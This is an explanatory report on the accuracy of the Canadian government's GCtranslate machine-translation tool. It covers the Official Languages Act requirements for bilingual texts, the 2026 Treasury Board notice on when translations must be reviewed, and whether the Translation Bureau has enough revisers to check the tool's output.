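In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement with people. For single passages, the figure is the correlation between the metric's and the annotators' preferences for one translation over another. For whole systems, it measures how well the metric identifies the better of two systems. Every metric in the table does much better on systems, probably because many of its mistakes on individual passages cancel out in the average. A government choosing between GCtranslate and DeepL could learn a lot from the best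 of these metrics, but an employee who wants to know whether a particular memo is safe to send would learn less.

Averages also hide rare errors. Suppose a metric gives 10,000 passages an average score of 95 out of 100, and ten of them contain a reversed instruction. Scoring those ten at 60 would lower the average by only 0.035 points. Some scoring methods make this worse by mixing accuracy with style. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, used a language model to score accuracy and fluency separately, then averaged the two scores. A translation in excellent French with a serious mistake could still score fairly well.

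Developers can also tune their systems to a metric, sometimes without intending to. Some systems produce many candidate translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest. If the organizers of a competition rank systems with a similar metric, those systems have an advantage that may have little to do with quality. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of this bias and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. In 2026 the WMT organizers decided not to release an automatic ranking.

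### What is known about GCtranslate's accuracy

The government has published two kinds of evidence about the quality of GCtranslate's output, and neither contains an error rate.

The Government of Canada user deck reports a satisfaction rate above 90% in a single line. It does not give the number of respondents, the wording of the question or whether respondents were reading French or English. Users who had been waiting days for a translation had good reason to be satisfied with an instant one, and many only needed the gist of an email. The figure is decent evidence that people liked the tool, but it is compatible with almost any rate of critical errors. If a tool made a critical error in one of every hundred documents, most users would never encounter one or would not recognize it.

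The other is a sentence in the Government of Canada news release of June 2026: "Translators assess the quality of the results." This is more promising, since translators can find errors that users miss. But the release doesn't say how many texts they assess, how they choose them, or what they have found. If translators see only the texts that employees send through "Ask a translator", their sample is biased towards difficult or important texts, because employees are more likely to ask for help with those. The release also says the government has improved the translations since the launch. To know that, the Bureau must have somehow compared the output before and after, so it may well have unpublished scores.

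Toh gave no accuracy figures in her talk for the Canada School of Public Service either. Her evidence of progress was the number of words translated and the number of organizations using the tool.

No published evaluation of GCtranslate has turned up, nor has any comparison with DeepL, general chatbots or human translators. DeepL and TradooIT would be the obvious tools to test it against, since Reevely and Hemmadi report that the Bureau's own translators use both. The comparison would be easy to run on unclassified texts.

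### Recent measurements of other systems

Results for other systems give some idea of what to expect, but they can't replace data on GCtranslate itself. The largest recent human evaluation, at WMT in 2026, covered 23 translation directions, none of them into or out of French. *In the Blind* (2026), a reanalysis of the published data, counted 561,481 marked errors in 102,060 annotated items across 48 systems, or 5.5 errors per item. Annotators rated 49.1% of the errors as major. They used a simpler method than MQM, grading each error as minor or major without recording its type.

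Those numbers are worse than should be expected for office emails in French. Some of the systems were weak, some of the languages have very little training data (such as Ligurian, a regional language of Italy), and the organizers want texts hard enough to separate good systems from better ones.

The same software can score differently on different tests. *Hy-MT3* used language models to score many systems from 0 to 100. On FLORES-200, an older set of test sentences, Microsoft Translator scored 89 for translation between English and other languages, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95. On the WMT texts from 2026, which are harder, they scored 67 and 89. Part of the drop is because the two tests cover different languages. But a department that tested only on the easier sentences would conclude that the two systems were close, even though they are 22 points apart on the harder texts.

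Tencent also tested its previous model on 5,000 samples of text from real use. It found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of the translations, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. The new model reduced the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would bring it to about 5.5%. These figures are more relevant to GCtranslate than the competition results because the texts came from actual users. However, the 56.0% includes problems of every severity, a language model did the scoring, and Tencent was measuring its own products. The figures also count samples rather than words, so a long text with one wrong word counts as much as a short one that is wrong throughout.

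A 2026 report by Intento, a company that sells translation technology, gives error rates per 1,000 words. *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026), an article on the website Auton AI News, cites the report's median severity-weighted scores of 31 for large language models and 58 for older translation engines. The summary at the top of the article omits the weighting, which affects what the scores mean. If a minor error counts as 1 and a major error as 5, a score of 31 could mean 31 minor errors, or six major errors and one minor one. If Intento is right, Reevely and Hemmadi's description of neural machine translation as older but more accurate than large language models was reasonable in 2025 but is now out of date. GCtranslate may then be less accurate than large language models if it is a dedicated translation model, though training on the Bureau's texts might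 make up some of the difference.

### The 33% to 60% hallucination figure

Voss gives a much higher headline figure, writing that large language models hallucinate in 33% to nearly 60% of translations. If this were true of everyday use, the models would be unusable for work, and their more than one billion users would presumably have noticed.

The figure comes from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Tianjin University and the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected about 4 million English sentences for translation into 11 languages, including French, and had four language models translate all of them, producing some 16 million translations. Three other language models then checked the translations for hallucinations. If at least two flagged a translation, it went to a team of five linguists, who confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

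The researchers made those 5,435 cases into a test and gave the source sentences to 17 models. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, hallucinated on 33.19% of them. Most of the others were below 58%, but one small model from ByteDance reached 83.99%, well outside the "33% to 60%" range. The test included only sentences that at least one model had already failed on, so these rates overstate how often models hallucinate in everyday use.

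The full set of 16 million translations gives a better idea of the everyday rate. It contained 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, or about one in 3,000 translations. The true rate could be higher, because the judges may have missed some hallucinations and others may have been left out of the final test. Wu and colleagues also plotted the rate by text length. It was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, or one in 400, lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer ones. The high rate for very short texts matters for GCtranslate because headings, table cells and Teams messages are often that short.

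The study counted only four kinds of failure: text left untranslated, text in the wrong language, invented information and meaningless repetition. It would not have counted a reversed instruction or a missing sentence, so even the lower figure is not an overall error rate. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are considerably better.

A smaller problem is how the researchers checked their automatic judges. They report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 93.68% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of hallucination. But they measured this on the 5,435 confirmed cases, which the same three models had already flagged. High agreement was therefore almost guaranteed, and the check couldn't measure how often the judges wrongly flag a good translation.

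### An audit that would give an answer

The government could measure GCtranslate's error rate with a fairly ordinary audit. It would start with a random sample of the texts that employees actually translate, divided by type of document. The user deck's lists of low-risk and high-risk documents, which run from Teams messages to contracts and safety advisories, could supply the types. A simple random sample would consist mostly of emails and might include no safety advisories at all. The auditors should therefore take more of the rare, important documents than their share of the total, report a rate for each type, and then combine them:

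overall rate = Σ (share of all documents that are of this type × error rate for this type)

They should also report English-to-French and French-to-English results separately. About 30% of GCtranslate's output is into English, and a good result in one direction could hide a bad one in the other. They should limit the number of passages taken from each document so that a few long documents don't dominate the sample. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of translation from English into Russian, took at most nine passages from each document, though its purpose was to balance news, literary, social media and spoken texts.

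The texts have to be recent. GCtranslate was trained on the Bureau's archive, so a test on old documents would partly measure how well the model had memorized their translations. Many of the texts will be Protected B, so the reviewers need security clearance and a secure place to work.

At least two qualified revisers should check each translation without knowing who or what produced it, with a third to settle disagreements about critical errors. Blind review matters because nearly everyone with the right skills has an interest in the result. The Bureau built the tool, and its translators may lose work to it.

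The same revisers should also score human translations of the same texts, mixed in with the machine's. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether two major errors per 1,000 words is high or normal for a translator working to a deadline. The human translations may not be better. *REBEAL* (2026) compared human reference translations with machine output in past MQM evaluations at WMT, and concludes in its title that the human references "are no longer the best translation".

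How people produce the human translations also matters. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Either the corrected translations were better, or the judge gives better ranks to translations that stay close to the structure of the source. Its developers said they couldn't tell which without human scores. An audit of GCtranslate should include both kinds of human translation, since the Bureau's translators now often start from a machine draft.

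For each text, the auditors should also keep both GCtranslate's output and the version the employee sent. Counting the errors in both would give the tool's own error rate and the error rate of the translations that colleagues and the public receive. The second rate could be much lower than the first if employees review carefully, or almost the same if they don't.

How many documents would this take? If critical errors are rare, the auditors may well find none, and a result of zero doesn't mean the rate is zero. Suppose a share *p* of all documents contain a critical error. The probability that a random sample of *n* documents contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 5%:

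(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no critical errors in 300 documents, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If they found one, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that revisers catch every critical error. If they catch only 80% and find none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the critical error rate is 1.25% rather than 1%.

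Even with a limit of 1%, many documents could contain critical errors. GCtranslate had translated 380 million words by June 2026. If the average document has 250 words, that is about 1.5 million documents, and 1% of them is 15,000. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditors would need to check 3,000 documents and find no critical errors. If the tool makes critical errors in 1% of documents and translators make them in 0.5%, the auditors would need to check roughly 4,700 documents from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

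Still, a first audit would take little work. Three hundred documents of 250 words each come to 75,000 words, about 0.03% of what the Bureau's professionals translated in 2025–26. Checking 300 emails and 300 public notices would be enough to show whether the tool has a serious problem with either.

For larger samples, a language model could screen tens of thousands of translations and send the suspicious ones to revisers. The auditors would first have to find out how many critical errors the model misses. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) could help, as it provides 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs in which professional translators marked hallucinations. It would not test how well the model finds other mistakes, such as a wrong date or an unofficial job title, so revisers would also need to check a random sample of the translations that the model did not flag.

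## What do the rules require before a machine translation is used?

GCtranslate has no published error rate, so the main protection against a bad translation is a person who checks it before others rely on it. The Official Languages Act sets out which texts must exist in both languages and how the two versions must compare. A May 2026 notice from the Treasury Board Secretariat sets out when a translator must check GCtranslate's output.

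### Which texts must be in both languages

Parliament passed the first Official Languages Act in 1969 and replaced it in 1988, chiefly to give effect to the language guarantees in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The latest reform became law on 20 June 2023. *An Explanation of the Substantive Amendments to the Official Languages Act* (2026) describes it as the first substantive change to the Act since 2005. Soublière, Tovar-Poitras and L’Homme, who wrote the paper in their own name, are Justice Canada lawyers.

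The Government of Canada's *Official Languages Act* (1988) binds "federal institutions", which include departments, Parliament, the federal courts and Crown corporations (companies that the state owns). Their duties depend on the kind of text:

| Part of the Act | Texts | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Part II | Statutes, regulations, documents the government tables in Parliament, official notices | Publish both languages at the same time, with equal authority |
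| Part III | Decisions of federal courts | Release both languages together if the decision sets a precedent, settles a legal question of general importance or follows a bilingual hearing; otherwise the second version can come later |
| Part IV | Communications with the public, and services | Offer either language at head offices, in the capital region and wherever demand is significant |
| Part V | Services and documents for employees | In the capital and other designated bilingual regions, provide staff services and widely used work documents in both languages |

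Under section 13 of the *Official Languages Act*, the two versions of a Part II text are "equally authoritative", so neither is legally a translation of the other. If an English notice forbids something and a translation error makes it optional in the French, a court can't apply the English just because it was written first. According to *Rebuilding Canada’s Bilingual Legislative Tradition*, judges interpreting statutes usually read both versions, give them the same weight and treat a discrepancy like any other ambiguity. A meaning that both versions share counts in the decision but doesn't settle it.

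Federal drafters write the English and French versions of a bill side by side, so machine translation poses less risk to statutes than to official notices, which also fall under section 13.

In the bilingual regions, where the work environment calls for it, Part V of the *Official Languages Act* requires managers to be "able to communicate in both official languages" with their staff. Since June 2025, employees there have also had a right to supervision in the language of their choice, whatever the language requirements of their own position. A manager who speaks only English probably couldn't meet these duties by running every message through GCtranslate, because the Act counts speech as communication and a manager who can't read French can't check the tool's output. However, managers who already held their posts in June 2025 can keep them under the new rule, and some may now depend on GCtranslate.

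### What equal quality means

The 2023 reform added section 3.1, which makes "substantive equality" the norm for interpreting language rights. Substantive equality concerns what people actually get, so a French version that is no use to its reader would fall short, even though having the text in both languages would satisfy formal equality. As Soublière and colleagues point out, the Supreme Court of Canada had already adopted this norm in *R. v. Beaulac* (1999), a case that also requires courts to interpret language rights according to their purpose.

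The Supreme Court applied the standard to government services in *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), which concerned economic development services for French speakers in a rural part of Ontario. It held that identical services for the two language communities may not be enough, depending on the nature of the service. But it held that the Act sets no minimum level of quality, so services can be equal even if they are poor in both languages.

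The test therefore compares the two versions. A vague French version of an equally vague English memo is acceptable, but if the English clearly states who qualifies for a benefit and the French omits that sentence, French speakers have received less information. No fixed number of errors makes two texts unequal. A clumsy phrase is unlikely to do so, while a reversed instruction in a public notice very likely would.

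These duties are the same however an institution produces a translation. A department may use the Bureau, an outside firm, a bilingual employee or software, as long as the result meets the Act's requirements. An accurate machine translation therefore satisfies the Act just as an accurate human one does, but a department can't excuse a bad translation by pointing out that GCtranslate, the government's own tool, produced it.

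The Act may have required some analysis before the roll-out began. Since 2023, section 41(7) has required each institution to consider how to avoid or reduce the direct harm that its "structuring decisions" may do to certain commitments, including the commitment to protect and promote French. Choosing one translation tool for the whole public service looks like such a decision, since it affects how employees produce much of the government's internal French. The tool may help French by encouraging employees to write in it, but the analysis is meant to test claims like this. The Secretariat's notice doesn't mention such an analysis.

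### The notice of May 2026

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published its notice on 21 May 2026, three weeks after the general roll-out began. The notice has a few operative clauses.

The first rule makes GCtranslate the default AI translation tool on supported government devices. The Secretariat bases this on a review of the tool's capabilities and its compliance with security and privacy standards, but gives no findings about accuracy.

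The notice comes under the Policy on Service and Digital, which governs technology and service delivery. The Secretariat is also responsible for official-languages policy, but its technology branch, the Office of the Chief Information Officer, is in charge here. Institutions send their paperwork to an AI mailbox, and the Secretariat expects to contact chief information officers and chief data officers about problems. These officials can check whether software is running on an employee's laptop, but they are less likely to notice bad French.

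The notice applies to institutions subject to that policy and is recommended to others as good practice. An institution outside the policy can therefore have full duties under the Official Languages Act but no obligation to follow the rule on review.

Another clause puts Shared Services Canada, the government's computing department, in charge of installing the tool together with the Bureau.

The main clause contains three instructions of different strength:

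- For routine internal translation, institutions "should adopt and use" GCtranslate as their default AI tool.
- For high-impact translations, "such as public-facing or for Ministers", institutions "must ensure" that a professional translator reviews the text, either at the Bureau or at a "departmental equivalent".
- For everything else that GCtranslate produces, review is "strongly recommended", so that both languages are of equal quality.

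The second instruction is the only firm requirement for review, and its limits are unclear. The words "such as" mean that other texts can be high-impact too, but the notice has no test for identifying them. A letter dismissing an employee is neither public nor meant for a minister, yet an error in it could be raised before a labour board. The notice also doesn't define "departmental equivalent". A department could reasonably assign the review to translators it employs or hires, but assigning it to a bilingual policy analyst would be harder to justify because the notice specifies a professional translator.

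The third instruction doesn't specify who should review the translation, so it could be the employee who ran it. An English speaker with weak French can check that the names, dates and headings are there, but not whether the translation presents a ban as optional.

The Secretariat only recommends this review, although it says the review supports the Official Languages Act and helps meet the Secretariat's own language policy. Requiring a professional to read every Teams message would be impractical, because people would go back to free websites. But the Act requires some internal texts in both languages, and the legal duty of equality is just as strong for those. Institutions are bound by that duty, even though their employees are given only a recommendation on how to meet it.

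### Does anyone verify the review?

Every institution must send the Secretariat a "confirmation of implementation" within 90 days of getting the tool. Parks Canada got it in May 2026, so its confirmation would have been due by August.

Institutions confirm that they have adopted GCtranslate. "Implementation" could also cover the rule on high-impact texts, since that rule is part of the notice's direction and the Secretariat says it will contact departments that haven't met the direction. But institutions don't have to report how many such texts they translated with the tool, how many a translator reviewed or what the translator changed. They also don't have to keep a record of the review or label a text as machine-translated. If an employee put unreviewed output on a public web page, the Secretariat would probably learn of it only if a reader complained.

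It is therefore hard to confirm or refute the union's complaint, reported by Vachon, that federal AI translations increasingly go out unreviewed. The government could settle much of the question by adding a field for the reviser's name to its publishing systems.

The Secretariat promises to monitor the tool's "implementation and performance closely" and to reassess the notice within two years, by May 2028. Performance could include accuracy, but the notice includes no measure of accuracy. If the reassessment happens in May 2028, the last institutions to get GCtranslate will have used it for about fourteen months.

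### The Bureau's advice

For a text that is neither public nor for a minister, the Translation Bureau advises employees to consider whether an error could harm their reputation or the organization's, misinform someone, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger someone's health or safety, or violate someone's language rights. If any of these could happen, they should ask a professional to review the AI translation or to translate the text from scratch.

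This is a sensible way to think about risk, but the question about misinformation is so broad that almost any text fails it. For example, an invitation with the wrong date misinforms everyone who receives it. Employees have to use some common sense, and two of them could easily reach different answers about the same memo.

The Government of Canada user deck from the pilot is easier to apply because it lists kinds of documents. Combined with the notice, the lists give these results:

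| Text | Notice of May 2026 | User deck |
|---|---|---|
| Informal email or Teams message | Review strongly recommended | AI translation appropriate |
| Invitation to an internal meeting | Review strongly recommended | AI translation appropriate |
| Minutes of an internal meeting | Review strongly recommended | AI translation appropriate |
| Strategic plan for internal use | Review strongly recommended | Errors could have serious consequences |
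| Memorandum to Cabinet | Translator must review | Errors could have serious consequences |
| News release, web page or official social media post | Translator must review | Errors could have serious consequences |
| Call for tenders | Translator must review | Errors could have serious consequences |

Laws, regulations and orders are also on the deck's list of documents in which errors could be serious. The deck tells users to review the output carefully themselves even for every document on the safer list.

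The two sources differ most on strategic plans. A department that follows only the notice could send a machine-translated plan to thousands of employees without a translator seeing it. The deck's treatment of minutes is weak, because some minutes record who agreed to do what, and people consult them in a dispute.

The Translation Bureau's earlier guidance, *Using new language technologies and machine translation*, was stricter. It advised people to use free online tools only for unprotected text on an unspecialized subject, and only if errors would have no consequences, "including non-compliance with the Official Languages Act". The output also had to be professionally revised before anyone distributed it. Some of these conditions addressed confidentiality concerns that GCtranslate largely resolves. But the Bureau gave the same advice about revision for tools that an organization had trained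 on its own data, because those tools make mistakes too.

GCtranslate is a trained tool, and its users distribute almost everything on the safer list except personal notes. The Bureau has in effect replaced a rule about whether a translation will be distributed with one about the consequences of an error. The new rule is more realistic for a tool meant for everyday messages, but it is harder to follow, because employees always know whether they are about to send something but often don't know what harm a mistake could do.

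### Parks Canada's instructions

At Parks Canada, for example, El-Komos, the vice-president for human resources, told employees in her message announcing the tool that careful review "remains essential" and that they "remain responsible for complying with the Official Languages Act". She strongly recommended consulting the Bureau about highly visible content, and about any text in which an error could affect safety, public services or the agency's reputation, or could lead to complaints or legal trouble.

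Her list is better than the notice's because it covers internal texts about safety. It is weaker on public texts because she only recommends professional review, which the Secretariat requires. The message may have gone out before the notice, which would explain the difference. An employee who had only this message could conclude that professional review of a public web page was optional.

An agency's warnings to hikers about bears, avalanches and washed-out bridges are public, so the notice requires a translator to review the French. Revision usually takes a business day, which may be too long for an urgent warning, but the notice makes no exception for emergencies. A park could prepare by having translators approve standard warnings in advance, leaving only the place and date to fill in.

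### A safety notice for staff

An internal safety notice doesn't fit clearly into any of the categories. Suppose a department's building manager needs to tell staff, "Employees must not use the north stairs during the repairs." She pastes the sentence into GCtranslate, and it returns French that means employees do not have to use the stairs. She doesn't read French well, and she emails both versions to the whole building.

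The notice probably needed a French version, because Ottawa is in the capital region, where Part V applies. A message about one week's repairs is probably not "regularly and widely used documentation", but it may well count as a service to employees. The Government of Canada also requires institutions there to take other reasonable measures to maintain a bilingual workplace, and it would be hard to argue that an English-only safety warning met that standard. The department might not have needed a French version in Calgary, which is outside the designated regions.

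The Secretariat's notice probably did not require a translator, because the text was internal and no minister would read it. Someone could argue that a safety warning is high-impact because of the words "such as", but the manager would have had to work that out herself. If she had taped the notice to the front door for visitors, it would have been public-facing and the firm requirement would have applied.

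The Bureau's advice is clearer. She should have asked a professional to review the French because a mistake could endanger someone's safety. Parks Canada's instructions would also have led her to the Bureau. The user deck might have misled her, since it lists health and safety advisories only among documents for public release.

The manager has therefore ignored strong advice without clearly breaking a rule. The department is legally responsible. The Act places its duties on "every federal institution", and a French-speaking employee's complaint would be about the institution, not the manager. El-Komos's statement that employees remain responsible makes sense as an internal rule, under which the manager answers to her employer. The notice does not make the Bureau responsible for output that its translators never saw. Even if one of them had approved the sentence, the department would still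 have sent it. If somebody got hurt on the stairs, workplace safety law would apply too.

### The 2016 tool

The government set a different limit for the Bureau's 2016 tool, which was for understanding texts and not for official translations. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the Bureau's head, Donna Achimov, told a parliamentary committee that whenever people used the tool, they saw a message that a professional should translate more official documents, with a link to order such a translation directly.

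The Bureau had tested the tool the previous summer with 300 public servants. Achimov said they mostly used it for short polite texts, emails between colleagues and out-of-office messages. The person who most needs to translate an out-of-office message is the one writing it, so the pilot users were probably already using a tool meant for reading to produce text for others, though some may have been trying to understand messages they had received.

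GCtranslate's rules allow employees to send its translations if the text is routine and internal, and to use them in public documents if a translator reviews them. The 2016 limit depended on whether the user was reading or publishing, while the current one depends on who will read the text and how an error could affect them.

Better technology since 2016 justifies a good part of the change. But the two uses carry different risks, however good the software is. Someone who translates a colleague's email to understand it knows that a machine translated it, and can ask the colleague about a strange sentence. The recipient of a translated email may not know that software was used. A short note at the bottom of the message would fix that.

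### The Commissioner's position

The Commissioner of Official Languages, who is independent of the government, investigates complaints under the Act and reports to Parliament. In 2024 Raymond Théberge, then Commissioner, wrote to the President of the Treasury Board about AI. Capital Current reported that he was concerned about bias, errors and the risk that AI would discourage the use of French. He insisted that AI should not weaken services in either language, but he welcomed tools like GCtranslate because they could support translation and help employees learn their second language.

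The two positions are compatible, but Théberge's welcome should not be given much weight now. He gave it in 2025, when a few organizations were testing a prototype, and his approval of the pilot does not commit his successor, Kelly Burke. She took office on 30 March 2026, according to her profile from the Office of the Commissioner of Official Languages, and the general roll-out began a month later.

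Searches found no complaint to the Commissioner about GCtranslate and no investigation of it. This is weak evidence that none exists, because under the *Official Languages Act* the Commissioner investigates in private and decides afterwards whether to publish a summary. She must give the institution at least 30 business days' notice before publishing.

In *Language czar probes CBC's posting of unilingual documents*, Beeby reported on a 2026 investigation by the Commissioner into CBC/Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, which posts records released under access-to-information law only in their original language. The investigation was not about machine translation, but software could translate such records almost for free. If the broadcaster followed the Secretariat's notice, though, a professional would have to review every page, which would remove much of the saving. An institution in this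 position may be tempted to publish the raw output or to stop publishing the records.

### What someone can do about a bad translation

Anybody can complain to the Commissioner, whichever official language they speak. She must normally investigate, but she may refuse if the matter is trivial or the institution has already corrected it. She could refuse a complaint about a single wrong word on a web page on either ground, particularly if the department fixes it quickly. A complaint about a pattern of errors would be harder to refuse. The Commissioner can also open an investigation without a complaint.

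In an investigation, she can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath, compel institutions to produce documents and enter their premises. If the Bureau keeps a list of GCtranslate's errors or has scored its translations, she could demand those records. An investigation is therefore one of the more promising ways to find out what lay behind the November report.

After an investigation, the Commissioner can report to the President of the Treasury Board and the head of the institution, and make non-binding recommendations. Before the 2023 reform, the Commissioner could do little more than publicize a refusal or go to court, but now has stronger options. Théberge told a Senate committee that his office had put most of those options into practice in 2024–25, along with a mediation service.

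One option is a compliance agreement, in which an institution accepts terms for meeting its obligations. For GCtranslate, the terms could include professional review of certain texts and regular reports on that review. If the institution breaks the agreement, the Commissioner can ask the Federal Court to enforce it. Complainants who join the agreement give up the right to take the same matter to court while it is in effect.

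The Commissioner can also issue an order, but Soublière and colleagues explain that she must first have investigated, made recommendations and warned the head of the institution. If the institution disobeys, she can file the order with the Federal Court, which makes it enforceable like an order of the court. This power covers services to the public and the language of work, so she could use it for both a faulty web page and the notice about the stairs. It also covers the duty to analyse structuring decisions, but not Part II, so she could not use it to correct the French of a regulation.

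Fines are very unlikely. The reform allows penalties of up to $25,000, but only against designated transport corporations that serve travellers, such as an airline or an airport. That part of the Act was not yet in force when Soublière and colleagues wrote.

Complainants can also go to the Federal Court themselves once they have complained to the Commissioner. The court can grant any remedy it considers "appropriate and just in the circumstances", including damages. Complainants would not need to prove that GCtranslate produced the text or that nobody reviewed it, because the Act concerns the result. The main evidence would be the English and French versions.

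## Are there enough translators to check the output?

The federal government stated in its 2026 budget that a person revises every GCtranslate text before anyone uses it, according to *Traduction : défendre l'expertise humaine face aux progrès technologiques* (Semah, 2026), an article in the Manitoba newspaper La Liberté. The Bureau has too few professional translators to do this, so the statement is almost certainly wrong if "a person" means one of them. It may be closer to the truth if it means the employee who ran the tool, but many of those employees can't judge the result.

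### What can a reviewer catch?

Someone who reads both languages well can compare a translation with its source and notice that a sentence is missing or that a ban now reads as optional. An English speaker with little French can check only the names, figures and layout. A French speaker who never sees the English will notice a garbled sentence but will miss a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, argues that better fluency has increased the risk for ordinary users because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Some are still obvious. In one of his examples, a Chinese university wanted to welcome new and old teachers and students to a dining hall, but ChatGPT's English translation invited new teachers to dine "before they pass away". A French reader, however, would have no reason to question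 a mistranslated notice saying that employees don't have to use the north stairs.

Wang searched Google for news reports about machine translation in public services rather than testing readers. This method finds failures but can't show how common they are. One case concerned the death of a two-year-old boy in Britain. A doctor had used Google Translate, instead of a telephone interpreter, to tell the boy's mother to take him to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The coroner found that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator. Wang doesn't show that the translation was wrong, but the mother knew little English and the doctor presumably couldn't read the translation, so neither could have found a mistake.

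Professionals do better, but they also miss errors. Poirier and Roy studied Ultrad, a machine translation system that the news agency La Presse Canadienne developed in 2018. The agency's journalists review all of Ultrad's French before publication, so it is a good test of routine review by people who write French for a living. Poirier and Roy concluded in 2023 that human correction was indispensable but not infallible. Journalists are not trained revisers, and translation software has improved a great deal since then, so the result may not apply exactly to the Bureau.

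Professionals can also learn to spot machine errors. The Government of Canada's workshop *La traduction automatique face aux problèmes fréquents en traduction* teaches this, but only to people who already translate or revise from English into French, so most GCtranslate users don't qualify. Training was rare in Britain too. Wang cites a 2024 survey of 2,520 British public-service professionals, at least a third of whom had used machine translation at work. 72% of respondents said machine translation had never come up in their workplace training.

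There is no public estimate of the share of GCtranslate's errors that reviewers catch, and that share matters as much as the tool's own error rate:

errors that remain = errors in the output × (1 − share caught)

Suppose 100 documents each contain one critical error. A professional who catches 80% of such errors would miss 20, while an employee who can't read French and catches only the 10% that involve a wrong number or name would miss 90.

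The Bureau could estimate the share of critical errors that revisers catch by having two revisers check the same translations separately. Suppose the first finds 40 critical errors, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first reviser found 24 of the second's 30, which suggests that the first catches about 80% of critical errors and that the total is about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Together the two found 46, so about four remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because an error that one reviser overlooks is often hard for the other to see.

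### How many revisers would it take?

The calculation is simple:

revisers needed = words per day × share checked ÷ words one reviser checks per day

The Translation Bureau's annual data don't include a revision rate, so the last number has to be an assumption. Dividing the 253 million words from 2025–26 by 683 translators and about 220 working days gives a translation rate of roughly 1,700 words per translator per day. The true figure is probably lower, since outside suppliers did some of the work. Checking a decent draft should be faster than translating from scratch, so the assumed revision rate is 5,000 words a day, or about 670 an hour.

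| Words through GCtranslate per working day | Basis | Revisers to check everything | Revisers to check 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Average inside PSPC during the pilot | 200 | 10 |
| 1.7 million | Average from October 2025 to June 2026 | 340 | 17 |
| 18 million | The whole public service, at PSPC's pilot rate | 3,600 | 180 |

The 5% share of high-impact text is an assumption, because the government has not published the real figure. Every estimate of the number of revisers would double if each reviser managed only 2,500 words a day, and halve if each managed 10,000. Allowing for vacations, sick leave and training would add about 14% to the number of revisers.

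The Bureau doesn't have enough translators to check everything GCtranslate produces. Even at 1.7 million words a day, checking it all would take half of the Bureau's 683 translators, who already have other work. That count also includes people on leave and translators who work in other languages. The shortage would be particularly bad for text translated into English, which makes up about 30% of the output and would take about 100 revisers to check. If the Bureau's translators split their time between translating into English and into French in the same proportions as its departmental work, only about 50 of them are available for English.

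Checking 5% is easy at the current volume, and it may not be extra work. If a department used to order a translation of a news release and now asks a translator to revise GCtranslate's draft, the translator should finish sooner. Translating 85,000 words a day from scratch would take about 50 people at 1,700 words each, compared with 17 to revise them. However, if the department would never have sent the text to the Bureau, all of the revision is extra work. Hersberger, the CAPE vice-president, told Reevely and Hemmadi that users' requests for a human review were adding to translators' workloads.

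The 18-million-word scenario assumes that every public servant uses the tool as much as PSPC's staff did. That is unlikely, because border officers and prison guards write less than procurement officers do. But even a third of that volume would require 60 revisers for the high-impact texts. The roll-out will not finish until March 2027.

The Bureau usually answers requests for help within one business day. It needs some spare capacity to do this, because even a small shortage of revisers quickly creates a backlog. If 17 revisers can check 85,000 words a day but employees submit 100,000, the backlog grows by 15,000 words a day. After 20 working days it reaches 300,000 words, which would take all 17 revisers three and a half days to check. Even without a backlog, one reviser would need four days to check a 20,000-word report. Four revisers could finish it in one day, but they might choose different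 terms.

If the Bureau can't check everything, users would have to check the rest. The average pilot user translated 1,250 words in a day, which would take nearly two hours to check at the pace assumed for a professional. Few employees will spend that long on emails and meeting notes, especially since many of them used the tool to save time. If the revision mentioned in the budget statement is done by users, it is probably often a quick look.

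A language model could reduce the revisers' work by screening the translations first. If it flagged 10% of the text at the current volume, about 34 revisers could check the flagged text.

### The planned loss of 339 employees

The Bureau plans to shrink while use of GCtranslate grows. Under its business plan for 2025 to 2030, it would not replace people who retire or resign, which would reduce its staff by 339, or almost a quarter. The Bureau says this is meant to keep it financially viable as demand for traditional translation falls.

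The fees that departments pay the Bureau go into a revolving fund, a standing permission from Parliament to spend money that the Bureau then has to earn back. Parliament pays for its own translation and interpretation through a separate budget. So when departments order less, the Bureau has to cut costs, raise its rates or run a deficit. The Translation Bureau's figures for 2024–25 and those for the following year show how quickly its position worsened:

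| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,269 | 1,172 |
| Translators | 730 | 683 |
| Student translators | 69 | 36 |
| Words translated for departments | 263 million | 210 million |
| Revenue of the revolving fund | $166.7 million | $141.6 million |
| Spending from the revolving fund | $163.1 million | $146.3 million |

The fund went from a surplus of $3.6 million to a shortfall of $4.7 million. Payroll is about three-quarters of its spending, so a persistent gap would be hard to close without reducing the number of employees.

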